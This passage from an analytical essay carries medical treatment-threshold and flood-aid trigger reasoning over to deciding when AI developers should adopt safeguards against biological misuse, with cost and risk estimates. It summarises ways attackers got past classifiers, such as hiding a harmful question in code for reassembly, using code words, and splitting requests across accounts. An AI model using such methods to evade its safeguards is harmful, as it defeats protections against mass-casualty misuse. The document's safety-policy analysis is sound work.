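This argument is about where a health service should direct its effort, and does not imply that a person with a 7% risk would be wrong to take the drug. But if doctors' time is scarce, it is a legitimate reason for a higher threshold, because time spent treating one patient is unavailable to others.

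German researchers found a similar economic result in *Statins for primary prevention of cardiovascular disease in Germany*. Germany's statutory health insurance had paid for statins only for people who had certain diseases or a ten-year cardiovascular risk above 20%. The researchers modelled thresholds of 15%, 10% and 7.5%. Treatment became less cost-effective at each lower threshold, but even at 7.5% it cost only €410 to €2,100 per QALY, depending on age.

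### How a small daily burden raises the threshold

Taking a pill every day for years can be a substantial burden, even if the pill is nearly free. Everyone who takes the drug bears this burden, though most of them would not have had a heart attack or stroke in that time even without it.

NICE's *More people could benefit from statins to reduce risk of heart attacks* (2023) estimates how many people have to take a statin for ten years to spare one of them from heart disease or a stroke. The last two columns assume that the drug is free and has no side effects, but add a hypothetical burden of taking it that is as bad as losing one day, or three days, of healthy life each year.

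| Ten-year risk | People spared per 1,000 treated | People treated for each one spared | Healthy days lost per person spared, at 1 day a year | At 3 days a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 50 | 500 | 1,500 |
| 10% | 40 | 25 | 250 | 750 |
| 20% | 70 | 14 | About 140 | About 430 |

Suppose that a heart attack or stroke takes away two years (730 days) of healthy life on average. If the burden of treatment is one day a year, treatment is worthwhile at all three levels of risk, and the break-even point is about 3.4%. At three days a year, treatment is clearly worthwhile at a 20% risk but falls just short at 10%. A three-day burden is less than 1% of each year, but it raises the threshold for a free and harmless drug from zero to about 10%.

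Sinclair, Cook and colleagues, including Pauker, derived a general version of this calculation in *When should an effective treatment be used?* (2001). They calculate the largest number of people doctors could treat to prevent one event before the total harm outweighed the benefit. In the example with three days a year, each person loses 30 days over the decade, so the limit is 24 people. At a 10% risk, doctors have to treat 25, one more than the limit.

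An AI developer who considers only how little computing a filter needs would be making the same mistake as someone who looked only at the price of the pill. If the filter slightly inconveniences millions of users, that inconvenience may make up most of C.

### Objections to treating people at low risk

Lowering the threshold makes many more people eligible for treatment. *Beyond 10-Year Risk*, a modelling study of Scotland, estimated that lowering it from 20% to 10% would make 58% of adults aged 40 or over without cardiovascular disease eligible for statins, up from 32%. Most people who took the drug would not benefit from it. Of 1,000 people with a 5% risk, 980 would take a pill for ten years without it preventing anything.

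This is the medical counterpart of the false alarm, and the reply is much the same. Nobody can tell in advance which 20 of the 1,000 people will benefit, so each has to decide based on a 2% chance of benefiting. Many could reasonably decline. Baker said in 2014 that NICE was not telling everyone with a 10% risk to take a statin, and the guideline leaves the decision to the patient after a discussion of the benefits and harms.

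Side effects are a more serious objection, because at low risk a fairly small harm can outweigh the benefit. The most familiar complaint is muscle pain, on which NICE had better evidence by 2023. About 16% of people taking the stronger statins reported it, but the drug was the likely cause in only about one in 12 of those cases. The drug therefore probably causes muscle pain in about 13 of every 1,000 people treated, whereas at a 5% risk it would spare 20 from heart disease or a stroke. Muscle pain is also usually much less serious than a stroke, and a patient who has it can stop taking the drug. The comparison still favours treatment, though by less than the drug's low price would suggest.

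A single national threshold also ignores differences between patients. Yebyo, Zappacosta and colleagues had found that the threshold at which the benefits of statins outweigh their harms depends on age, sex, how often the drugs cause harm, and the chance of dying of something else first. Because these factors vary between countries, they recalculated the thresholds for 186 countries in *Global variation of risk thresholds for initiating statins for primary prevention* (2020). NICE partly addresses the differences between patients by allowing treatment below 10% for people who want a statin, but people whose own threshold is above 10% can only decline the offer.

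Some critics suspected that members of the 2014 guideline group had conflicts of interest. Pulse's *Using statins to lower CV risk* calls these concerns unfounded, because NICE did not recommend any branded drug still under patent. This makes it less likely that drug companies stood to gain much from the change, but does not show whether the group judged the side effects correctly.

Others worry that the pills will replace healthier living. Naveed Sattar, a professor of metabolic medicine at the University of Glasgow who has consulted for makers of statins, told the Science Media Centre that treating people whose risk is below 10% made sense. But he added that wider use of statins would not meaningfully improve the nation's health without better diets and more exercise. NICE's guidelines likewise tell doctors to discuss lifestyle changes before offering statins.

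### The thresholds doctors use

Doctors seldom calculate a threshold, but researchers can infer one from the decisions they make. Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015), in *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, showed 200 clinicians, from the United States and Switzerland, online descriptions of patients who might have a common acute illness. The researchers varied the stated probability of disease at random. Each clinician then chose to rule the disease out, order tests or rule it in. From the answers, the researchers estimated a lower threshold, at which doctors begin to test, and an upper one, at which they treat without testing. (Pauker and Kassirer had derived such a pair in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980).)

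- For influenza, US doctors began testing at a probability of 4.5% and treating at 55%. The Swiss thresholds were 32% and 68%.
- For acute coronary syndrome, a group of heart emergencies that includes heart attacks, the US thresholds were 3.8% and 76%. The Swiss thresholds were 0.7% and 58%.
- For pneumonia, US doctors began treating at 48% and Swiss doctors at 64%.

The differences between the two countries were statistically significant only in testing for influenza and treating acute coronary syndrome. Ebell, Locatelli and Senn suggest that the countries' health systems may explain these differences.

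The clinicians in the experiment had treatment thresholds for pneumonia of 48% or 64%, far above the Institute of Medicine chapter's figure of less than 10%. The lower figure applies when the doctor must either treat or do nothing, whereas these clinicians could order a test first, so they lost little by waiting for more certainty. Their answers therefore do not show that doctors are too slow to treat when no test is available. The patients were also imaginary, and doctors might be more or less cautious with real ones.

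In the experiment, doctors' thresholds did vary sensibly with the disease. Doctors in both countries wanted tests over a wider range of probabilities for acute coronary syndrome, where either error can be very harmful, than for influenza.

Djulbegovic and colleagues report that few doctors use the threshold model at the bedside, and that the thresholds doctors act on may be above or below those calculated from the model. Some researchers suggest that doctors may be trying to avoid regret or relying partly on intuition. Djulbegovic and colleagues find two other explanations more convincing: the calculations often leave out what patients want, and researchers have applied the model to decisions it does not fit.

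### Counting the same outcome twice

The model requires the probability of disease to be independent of the harm the disease does. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the two are not independent when doctors define the disease by the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent. Their example is a trial of rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, in patients who had already had one clot. The question was whether they should keep taking a drug to prevent another.

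Over 6 to 12 months, 7.1% of patients on a placebo had a new clot, compared with 1.3% of those on rivaroxaban. The drug therefore prevented about 81% of new clots, but it also caused bleeding in an extra 4.8% of patients. To simplify the calculation, Djulbegovic and colleagues first treat a bleed and a clot as equally bad.

No guideline recommends anything like withholding the drug until a new clot is 83% likely. A careless analyst could get a treatment threshold of 83% by dividing the harm, 4.8%, by the benefit, which is 81% of 7.1%. That threshold seems to require doctors to wait this long if "disease" means a new clot.

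The calculation is wrong because it counts the rarity of new clots twice. The 7.1% used to calculate the benefit already reflects that most patients will not have a new clot, but the analyst then compares the resulting threshold with the probability of a new clot. An 83% threshold would make sense only for the probability that a patient has a condition with a 7.1% risk of clotting. These patients certainly have that condition, because they have already had a clot.

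The solution is to set the probability of disease at 1 and calculate a threshold for the outcome instead. This threshold is the extra risk of bleeding (4.8%) divided by the share of clots that the drug prevents (81%), or 5.9%. The average patient's risk of a clot without the drug is 7.1%, so treatment is worthwhile. This is the cost-loss formula C/(eL) again, with one clot as the unit of loss. NICE's 10% threshold for statins is of the same kind, because it refers to the risk of a future heart attack or stroke, not the probability that the patient has a disease now.

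Patients' preferences can change the treatment threshold considerably. Most patients consider a bleed about three-quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. For those at one extreme, who would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, the threshold is 0.3%.

A developer would make the same kind of error with an AI model by defining a dangerous model as one that somebody will use to cause a catastrophe, while using a value of L that already allows for how unlikely misuse is. This would count the unlikelihood of misuse twice, as in the earlier filter example, and lead the developer to leave off a worthwhile filter.

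The medical solution also applies once a developer has confirmed that its model has the dangerous capability. Then p is 1, and the remaining uncertainty is whether anyone will misuse the model. In the earlier example, the 0.5% chance of an attack would be 200 times the break-even probability for the full loss, so the filter would clearly be worth having. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that the accuracy of a diagnostic test stops mattering when the diagnosis is certain. Similarly, further tests for the same capability wouldn't help this developer, which would need evidence about who might attempt an attack and what else could stop them.

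## Choosing among several safeguards of rising cost

The cost-loss rule and the treatment threshold each compare one measure with doing nothing, but an AI developer usually has several measures to choose from. It can filter requests about biological weapons, let only vetted people use the model's advanced biology skills, or withhold the model.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has listed safeguards against biological misuse and their weaknesses. People can get past a filter by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking steps or spreading it across several accounts. Checking users' identities makes that harder, but it slows down legitimate users, raises privacy concerns and can fail against stolen identities. Using both safeguards will therefore usually prevent more harm than using the filter alone, but it costs more.

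### A threshold for every step

Suppose a developer lists its safeguards from cheapest to most expensive and compares two adjacent ones. The cheaper safeguard costs C₁ in total and prevents a share e₁ of the loss L. The more expensive one costs C₂ in total and prevents a share e₂. If the probability of danger is p, the expected cost, including the loss that is not prevented, is C₁ + p(1 − e₁)L with the cheaper safeguard and C₂ + p(1 − e₂)L with the more expensive one.

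Moving up the list adds C₂ − C₁ to the price. If the model is dangerous, it also averts a further (e₂ − e₁)L of harm. The step is worth taking when p is above

p* = (C₂ − C₁) / [(e₂ − e₁)L].

If the cheaper option is to do nothing, C₁ and e₁ are both zero and the formula becomes C/(eL), the rule for a single measure.

In the following example, the loss is 100 and all figures are invented. Each cost is a total, so the 1 in the third row includes the 0.1 for the filter.

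| Option | Total cost | Share of loss prevented | Extra cost | Extra loss averted | Threshold for the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Filter | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 60 | 0.17% |
| Filter and vetted access | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 20 | 4.5% |
| Withholding the model | 20 | 1 | 19 | 20 | 95% |

The developer should switch on the filter once the probability of danger passes 0.17%, or about one in 600. It should add vetted access at 4.5%, and withhold the model only if it is at least 95% sure that the model is dangerous.

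Very weak evidence is therefore enough to justify the filter, and the developer can switch it on without knowing whether p is 1% or 4%.

The filter and vetted access also make withholding much harder to justify. If withholding were the only option, its threshold would be 20 divided by 100, or 20%. With the cheaper safeguards in place, only 20 of the original 100 is left to avert and withholding costs an extra 19, so its threshold rises to 19 divided by 20, or 95%. If withholding cost 25 in total instead of 20, the extra cost would be 24, which is more than the 20 left to avert. The developer should then release the model with the other safeguards even if it were certain the model was dangerous.

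The expected costs show how the best option changes with p:

| Option | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 50% | p = 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 1 | 10 | 50 | 98 |
| Filter | **0.5** | 4.1 | 20.1 | 39.3 |
| Filter and vetted access | 1.2 | **3** | **11** | 20.6 |
| Withholding the model | 20 | 20 | 20 | **20** |

If the probability of danger is 10%, the filter alone removes more than half of the expected cost of doing nothing, and vetted access reduces that cost to 3. Withholding the model would cost twice as much as releasing it with no protection.

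The threshold for vetted access should come from comparing the whole package with the filter alone, not with doing nothing. The package costs 1 and averts 80, so it beats doing nothing when the probability is above 1.25%. At 2%, however, the filter alone has the lowest expected total cost, at 0.9, compared with 1.4 for the package and 2 for doing nothing.

The 95% threshold for withholding depends heavily on how well the cheaper safeguards work. If testers found a way around them, so that the filter and vetted access together prevented only half of the loss, withholding would avert 50 instead of 20, and its threshold would fall to 38%. A developer that finds a serious flaw in its filter therefore has a reason to withhold the model even if it has learned nothing new about what the model can do. A larger loss also lowers the threshold. If L were 1,000, the costs stayed the same and the safeguards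 worked as originally assumed, the threshold would be 9.5%.

### Options that are never the best choice

Sometimes an option should be left off the list. Suppose the developer could also have staff review suspicious conversations. The filter and the reviewers together would cost 0.7 and prevent 65% of the loss.

Adding reviewers to the filter costs an extra 0.6 and averts an extra 5, so that step is justified only if the probability of danger is above 12%. Replacing the reviewers with vetted access costs another 0.3 and averts another 15, so the threshold for that step is only 2%. Whenever the danger is likely enough to justify adding reviewers, the developer should therefore choose vetted access instead.

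The reviewers are never the best choice at any probability. Below 4.5% the filter alone is cheaper, and above 4.5% vetted access is. At exactly 4.5%, those two options both have an expected cost of 1.9, while the option with reviewers costs about 2.3. Health economists call this "extended dominance". The remedy is to strike out the option and recalculate the threshold between its neighbours, which brings back the original 4.5%. In a correct list, the thresholds rise from each step to the next. (An option that costs more than another and prevents less is also dominated, but that is easier to spot.)

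The developer has to estimate how much harm each combination of safeguards prevents, because their separate effects do not add up. If a filter would stop 60% of the harm by itself and vetting users would stop 50% by itself, the two cannot stop 110% together. The filter would have blocked many of the people whom vetting turns away.

### When one designation triggers everything

Some safety policies attach several safeguards to a single level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier Anthropic policy under which a model that reached a capability threshold needed an upgrade to a higher "ASL Standard" (AI Safety Level). One company framework listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups prompt filtering, real-time monitoring and access controls at the same level.

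In the example, suppose that a designation switches on the filter, vetted access and withholding all at once. The developer can then either apply all three safeguards, at a cost of 20, or apply none. The threshold for applying all three is a 20% probability of danger.

Bundling the safeguards can lead the developer to do too little or too much. At a probability of 10%, the developer leaves the model unprotected at an expected cost of 10, although the filter and vetted access would reduce it to 3. At 30%, the developer withholds the model at a cost of 20, although the same two safeguards would reduce the expected cost to 7. The difference is largest at 20%, where the expected cost is 15 higher with the bundle than with separate triggers.

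In practice, the filter and vetted access could be delayed even longer. Staff who know that a designation will stop a release have a strong reason to ask for more proof before making it. If they required the 95% probability of danger that justifies withholding as a separate step, a model with a 90% chance of being dangerous would be released without even a filter. The expected loss would be 90, compared with 19 if the filter and vetted access had their own triggers.

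The worst bundles combine a very cheap safeguard with a very expensive one. If the designation triggered only the filter and vetted access, its threshold would be 1.25%, and the developer would never do more than 0.65 worse than with separate triggers. Safeguards with similar thresholds can share a trigger without much loss. A single trigger is also easier to write down, and outsiders can check more easily whether a company has kept to it.

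*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends requiring staff in a government-led AI project to report a capability well before it reaches the level that would pause development or deployment. A report is much less disruptive than a pause, so it should have a much lower threshold.

### Staged triggers in humanitarian aid

Aid agencies have been experimenting with separate triggers for different actions for about a decade. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015) proposed that a fund pay for each action automatically once a forecast reached the probability that justified it. A low chance of flooding might justify an emergency drill, because little is lost if the flood does not come, but it would not justify an evacuation.

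Their rule, like the medical formula, lets the cost of acting depend on whether the danger is real. Acting in vain can cost more, for example because staff must return supplies to the warehouse. If acting costs 1 and the loss is 100, an extra cost of 1 for acting in vain roughly doubles the threshold, from 1% to 2%.

#### Floods on the Jamuna River

In June 2020, UN agencies and the Red Cross and Red Crescent agreed on a plan for monsoon floods on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund set aside $5.34 million. The plan, *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020), has two triggers, both based on forecasts for a gauging station at Bahadurabad.

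| | Readiness trigger | Activation trigger |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast** | Ten days ahead, a chance of more than 50% that the river's flow will pass 100,000 cubic metres per second over three days | Five days ahead, a water level at least 0.85 metres above the government's "danger level" |
| **Main actions** | Check recipients' mobile payment accounts, finish the lists of recipients, move supplies closer to them | Send about $53 to each household, hand out animal feed, watertight storage drums and hygiene kits |
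| **Spending** | Only agreed preparation costs, which agencies keep to a minimum | The full budget |

If the second trigger had not followed by the end of the monsoon season, the agencies would have repaid whatever they had not spent.

A 50% chance is a low requirement here because it refers to a flow that the river reaches about once in five years, whereas the activation trigger was meant for a rarer flood. Hassan (2021), in *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh*, applied both triggers to records going back to 1987. The river would have set off the readiness trigger five times, and activation would have followed twice. So agencies that start preparing have roughly a 40% chance of going on to send the money, though this estimate rests on only five cases. The activation trigger would also have gone off three times without the readiness trigger going off first.

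An AI filter prevents harm by itself, whereas preparations such as phoning people to check their accounts help in a flood only by letting the money arrive in time. The preparations are therefore worthwhile if 40% of the benefit from faster aid exceeds their cost. Some of the aid would be impossible without them, because the Red Cross and Red Crescent needed the full ten days to deliver their share. An AI developer could use the same reasoning to build an identity-checking system before it has enough evidence to restrict anyone's access.

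The river set off the readiness trigger on 4 July 2020, a few days after the agencies had finished the plan. The fund released the money within four hours, and the World Food Programme began phoning households. After the activation trigger on 11 July, it sent cash to 23,434 of them, starting on 14 July. The flood was forecast to peak at the gauging station on 17 July. In the severe flood of 2019, cash from the same fund arrived 100 days after the peak.

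Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early?*, compared households that received cash with others on the same lists that missed out because they had no working account with the programme's only payment company. Three months later, children in the households that received cash were 5% more likely to have eaten at least three meals the day before. In a later survey, these households were 62% less likely to recall going a whole day without food during the flood. They had also been more likely to move people and livestock to safety. The cash was not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not see.

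The programme activated again in 2024, this time with a randomised trial. *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) compared villages that received cash two days before the flood peak with villages that received the same amount about a month after it, and pooled the results with those of a similar trial in Nepal. Soon after the floods, households with early cash scored 2.4% higher on a measure of food consumption and were less depressed. Once the other villages had received their money, the two groups were about equal, so early payment helped households for a time without leaving them worse off later.

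These results are good evidence for sending cash early, though the gain in food consumption was small. They are weaker evidence for having two triggers, because neither study compared the programme with a version that had only one. Severe floods followed the forecasts in both years, so the studies could not measure the cost of acting when no severe flood follows. Christian and colleagues say they did not test what happens when a wrong forecast causes money to go to the wrong places.

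The agencies have kept the two stages but changed the readiness trigger. According to *From Inception to Impact* (2025), it now requires a more than 50% chance of a flow that the river reaches only once in ten years. This should reduce wasted preparations, but it could also leave the agencies unprepared for more floods.

### Warning levels between the biological thresholds

A June 2026 proposal would apply similar staged triggers to AI and biological weapons. Developers would keep their existing capability thresholds as red lines but add warning levels between them. Anthropic, for example, has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for novel ones (CB-2). It has added protections against novel weapons for a model it judged to be below CB-2.

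The main argument for the proposal is that the existing thresholds describe the end of a long process that nobody can ethically test in full. Developers have to rely on substitutes, such as quick tests and trials with volunteers, who may not resemble the people most likely to attempt an attack.

This makes it much easier to conclude that a model is below a threshold than above it. A developer needs evidence about nearly the whole process of making a weapon to show that a model has crossed the threshold, but can argue that it hasn't by pointing to one step the model might fail. Even honest staff could keep finding such a step as the model steadily improved. They might still add safeguards, but no advance commitment would require them to.

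The warning levels would instead track separate bottlenecks, the steps that now stop most people. Developers would set them using results they can collect, such as how quickly volunteers finish a laboratory task with the model's help, or how often a human has to correct the model. A model that made one bottleneck much easier to get past would set off a warning even if others remained. The developer would then have to explain any decision not to add protection. Because the levels would be public and fixed beforehand, staff would have less room to reinterpret a disappointing result, and outsiders could follow the decision more easily.

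The proposal does not specify the levels, and the strongest objection is that nobody yet knows enough to set them. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to derive minimum thresholds that every company could share. They estimated expected harm by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance that each succeeds and the damage a successful one does. For cyberattacks, they could start from an estimate of current losses, about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological attacks, they found too little evidence to support any number.

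A single bottleneck is also hard to interpret without knowing about the others. Anterola and colleagues model a cyberattack as a chain of stages that must all succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose making a biological weapon works the same way, with five stages, and a new model raises an attacker's chance at one stage from 20% to 60%.

- If the attacker has a 50% chance at each of the other four stages, the chance of overall success rises from 1.25% to 3.75%.
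- If one of those four stages has only a 1% chance, the chance of overall success rises from 0.025% to 0.075%.

The laboratory result and the warning would be the same in both cases, but the increase in expected harm is 50 times as large when the other stages are fairly easy. That difference could be enough to justify vetted access in that case and only a filter in the other.

The objection is much less serious for cheap safeguards. In the example with a loss of 100, the filter alone is the right choice when the probability of danger is between 0.17% and 4.5%, and the developer should keep it as part of the package up to 95%. A warning level that switched on a filter could therefore be badly calibrated and still do more good than harm.

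However, a developer that followed the step-by-step rule would probably have its filter on before its model reached any warning level, because once a model passes most of the quick biology tests, it would be hard to argue that the chance of danger is below one in 600. The new levels would matter most for measures in the middle of the list, such as vetted access. To decide on those measures, the developer needs to know whether the probability is above or below about 4.5%, and a rough guess about one laboratory task is not enough to determine that.

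## Estimating the cost and the averted loss for an AI model

All the costs and losses in the AI examples so far were invented. Researchers have published figures that can replace some of them for a filter against biological misuse. The threshold is C/(eL), where C is the filter's yearly cost, L is the yearly harm that a capable model would add without the filter, and e is the share of that harm the filter would prevent. Anthropic has measured part of C, but L and e have to come from forecasts about attacks that have never happened, and L alone is uncertain by a factor of about a hundred.

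### The falling cost of a filter

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers because they learn from examples that a language model writes to illustrate a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a version that blocks information about chemical weapons. They used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The model refused 14% of the jailbreaks without the filter and more than 95% with it.

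Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the filter added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the share of real traffic that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, so its true size is uncertain.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a system that needed much less computing. The older filter had checked the user's request and the model's answer separately, which left it open to attack. Some attackers had scattered a harmful question through a long piece of computer code and told the model to reassemble it. Others had told the model to use code words, so that its answer looked harmless when checked without the request. Cunningham and colleagues therefore first built an "exchange classifier", which reads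 the request and the answer together. It was harder to fool, but it needed 50% more computing than the older filter.

They then reduced the computing in two steps. First, a small classifier screened every exchange and passed only the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a larger classifier. Later they replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula that checks for signs of harmful content in the numbers the model already computes as it writes. The probe adds almost no computing. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier.

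| System | Computing used (older filter = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attack queries | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older filter | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

In the computing column, Cunningham and colleagues give each figure as a percentage of what the older filter used, not of the cost of running the model. The final system, listed at 3.5%, adds roughly 1% to that cost for traffic to Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The two numbers are consistent, since the older filter that Sharma and colleagues measured added 23.7%, and 3.5% of that is about 0.8%. Their filter is not exactly the one in the table, however.

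The improvement in refusals is less clear because its size depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% of queries in 2025 to 0.05%. The drop is only about a third when measured from the 0.073% refused by the older filter in the table, so most of the saving is in computing.

The cheaper system seems to protect at least as well. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts to get past it and found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. A count of one is too small to show that the final system is safer than the two before it, but finding so few is some evidence that Anthropic did not save money by weakening the filter.

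#### Costs that the measurements leave out

An average refusal rate doesn't show who gets refused. A rate of 0.05% is one query in 2,000, which most users would never notice. But if biologists sent 1% of all queries and received all of the refusals, the filter would block one in 20 of theirs. Real refusals probably do fall more heavily on biologists. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the models best at refusing dangerous questions also refuse more legitimate ones, mostly on subjects closely related to dangerous knowledge. Some of those questions will come from people working on vaccines or outbreaks, and a refusal could harm them far more than it harms a typical user.

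The measurements also leave out the salaries of the people who build, test and update the filter.

To turn the percentages into dollars, suppose for simplicity that one company develops all the models that might have the capability. Suppose also that it spends $50 billion a year running its models, that its users send five billion queries a day, and that each blocked query loses 50 cents of value on average. (All three figures are invented.) The extra computing then costs $500 million a year, and the blocked queries cost about $460 million, for a total of roughly $1 billion.

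On the same assumptions, the filter from January 2025 would have cost about $15 billion a year, made up of $11.9 billion for computing and $3.5 billion for blocked queries.

### The harm a capable model would add

The most detailed public estimate of the loss comes from Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, considered one kind of attack, in which a person acting alone or a very small group makes a virus and starts an epidemic. He multiplied together six quantities:

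1. The number of people who might do it, in three groups: about 150,000 with a PhD in laboratory biology, 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and 200 million others.
2. The share of each group who could make a virus in a laboratory, which he put at 20%, 1% and 0.1%.
3. The share of those who could get the materials and carry out the plan without being caught.
4. The share who would try in a given year, from 0.3 per million among the PhDs to 0.01 per million among the others.
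5. The chance that an attack would cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people, about 20%.
6. The number of deaths if it did, about 2.5 million.

These figures give a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic each year without further help from AI, and about 2,000 expected deaths a year.

Righetti then supposed that AI models passed two tests. In the first, a randomised trial would show that 11% of science and engineering graduates could make a virus as complex as influenza with a model's help, compared with 1% without it. In the second, graduates using a model would write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rated "satisfactory". He also assumed that the PhDs would succeed twice as often and that people in the other two groups would be twice as likely to try, since an attack that seems more achievable may tempt more people.

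The number of people able to make a virus and avoid being stopped then rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.05%. The chance rises proportionally less than the number of people because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti thinks are less inclined to attack. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

The difference is 12,000 deaths a year. Righetti values each at $8.75 million, in line with US government practice, which makes the loss about $100 billion a year.

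#### How far to trust the $100 billion

Righetti's 90% range for deaths in the AI scenario is 1,200 to 305,000 a year, and his range for the loss is $10 billion to $1 trillion. His evidence is strongest for the size of the three groups and for how deadly epidemics are, because he can draw on censuses and centuries of epidemics. It is weakest for how many people would try to start an epidemic. He had to estimate that partly from the rates at which members of other extremist movements turn to violence, and few of those people wanted to cause an epidemic.

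The $100 billion figure may be too low because it leaves out economic damage, illness, chemical weapons, anthrax, and attacks by larger groups or states. It is also close to the middle of the range of results from Righetti's simulations, but the cost-loss rule uses the average, which is pulled up by a small chance of an enormous epidemic. Multiplying the added yearly risk of 0.9 percentage points by 2.5 million deaths gives 22,500 extra deaths instead of 12,000, which would nearly double the loss.

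Other choices would lower the estimated loss. Righetti lists values of $3 million or less per death as defensible when the calculation covers the whole world and not only rich countries. At $3 million per death, the loss is $36 billion.

Righetti also asked six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events, to review his figures and make their own estimates. The median estimate of the 11 reviewers rose from 2,000 deaths a year to 8,000 in the AI scenario, where estimates ranged from 550 to 250,000. This increase of 6,000 is half of Righetti's. For the six experts alone, the median rose only from 5,000 to 7,000.

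The experts' figures are hard to use as they stand. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6% a year, while their median estimate of deaths rose by only 40%. AI help with known viruses would mostly make epidemics more frequent without making them less deadly, so the two estimates should have risen by similar proportions. The mismatch is probably because the difference between two group medians does not give the increase that a typical expert had in mind. With only six experts, one or two unusual answers can change that difference a lot.

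The reviewers are not an independent check either, because they read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before giving their own numbers. A larger survey, whose participants had not seen his estimates, provides better evidence. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The increase of 0.95 percentage points is close to Righetti's 0.9, though it assumes a much more helpful model and counts only larger epidemics.

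#### Evidence that changes p but not L

The same experts raised their estimate to 1.5% assuming that a model could match a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

The real risk probably did not jump to 1.5% that spring. In a randomised trial that summer, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 77 forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet-only group to complete them.

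After learning the result, the forecasters who took a second survey lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial is evidence that the models of mid-2025 lacked the capability, so it lowers p for those models, but a developer should not reduce L because of it. The forecasters still expected a more capable model to raise the risk. They would put it at 0.7% if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, and at 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded.

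### How much of the harm a filter would prevent

A filter's success rate against jailbreaks is a poor guide to e. If the filter stops 95% of attempts, an attacker can try again with a different prompt, so it might prevent much less than 95% of the harm. It could also prevent more than 95%, because making a virus takes many steps and a novice who gets help with only a few of them may still fail.

Williams and colleagues asked about the harm directly. They asked participants to keep assuming that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but also to assume that AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks and that the law required synthetic DNA companies to check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. With these measures, the median expert's estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4%.

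The capability had added 0.95 percentage points to the yearly risk, and the two measures together removed 0.85 points, or about 89% of the increase. The published summaries do not give each measure's share of the reduction. DNA screening alone could achieve much of the reduction, since a novice with perfect instructions still needs the DNA.

Nobody has measured how much of the 89% is due to the safeguards on the models. The calculation below assumes half, so e is about 0.45.

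### A worked threshold

With a loss of $100 billion and an e of 0.45, the filter would avert about $45 billion a year if the model had the capability. At a cost of $1 billion a year, the action threshold is 1 divided by 45, or about 2.2%.

If the cost fell tenfold, to $100 million, the threshold would be 0.22%. The 2025 filter, at $15 billion a year, would have had a threshold of about 34%. Cheaper protection can therefore change the right decision about a model even if engineers learn nothing new about how dangerous it is, much as cheap generic statins made treatment worthwhile for people at lower risk.

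The thresholds in this table all assume that the filter prevents 45% of the loss.

| Source of the loss estimate | Extra deaths a year | Loss a year | Threshold if the filter costs $1 billion | Threshold if it costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 12,000 | $100 billion | 2.2% | 0.22% |
| Righetti, at $3 million per death | 12,000 | $36 billion | 6.2% | 0.62% |
| All 11 reviewers (medians) | 6,000 | $53 billion | 4.3% | 0.43% |
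| The six experts (medians) | 2,000 | $18 billion | 13% | 1.3% |
| Righetti, if AI also helps find new viruses | 50,000 | $440 billion | 0.5% | 0.05% |

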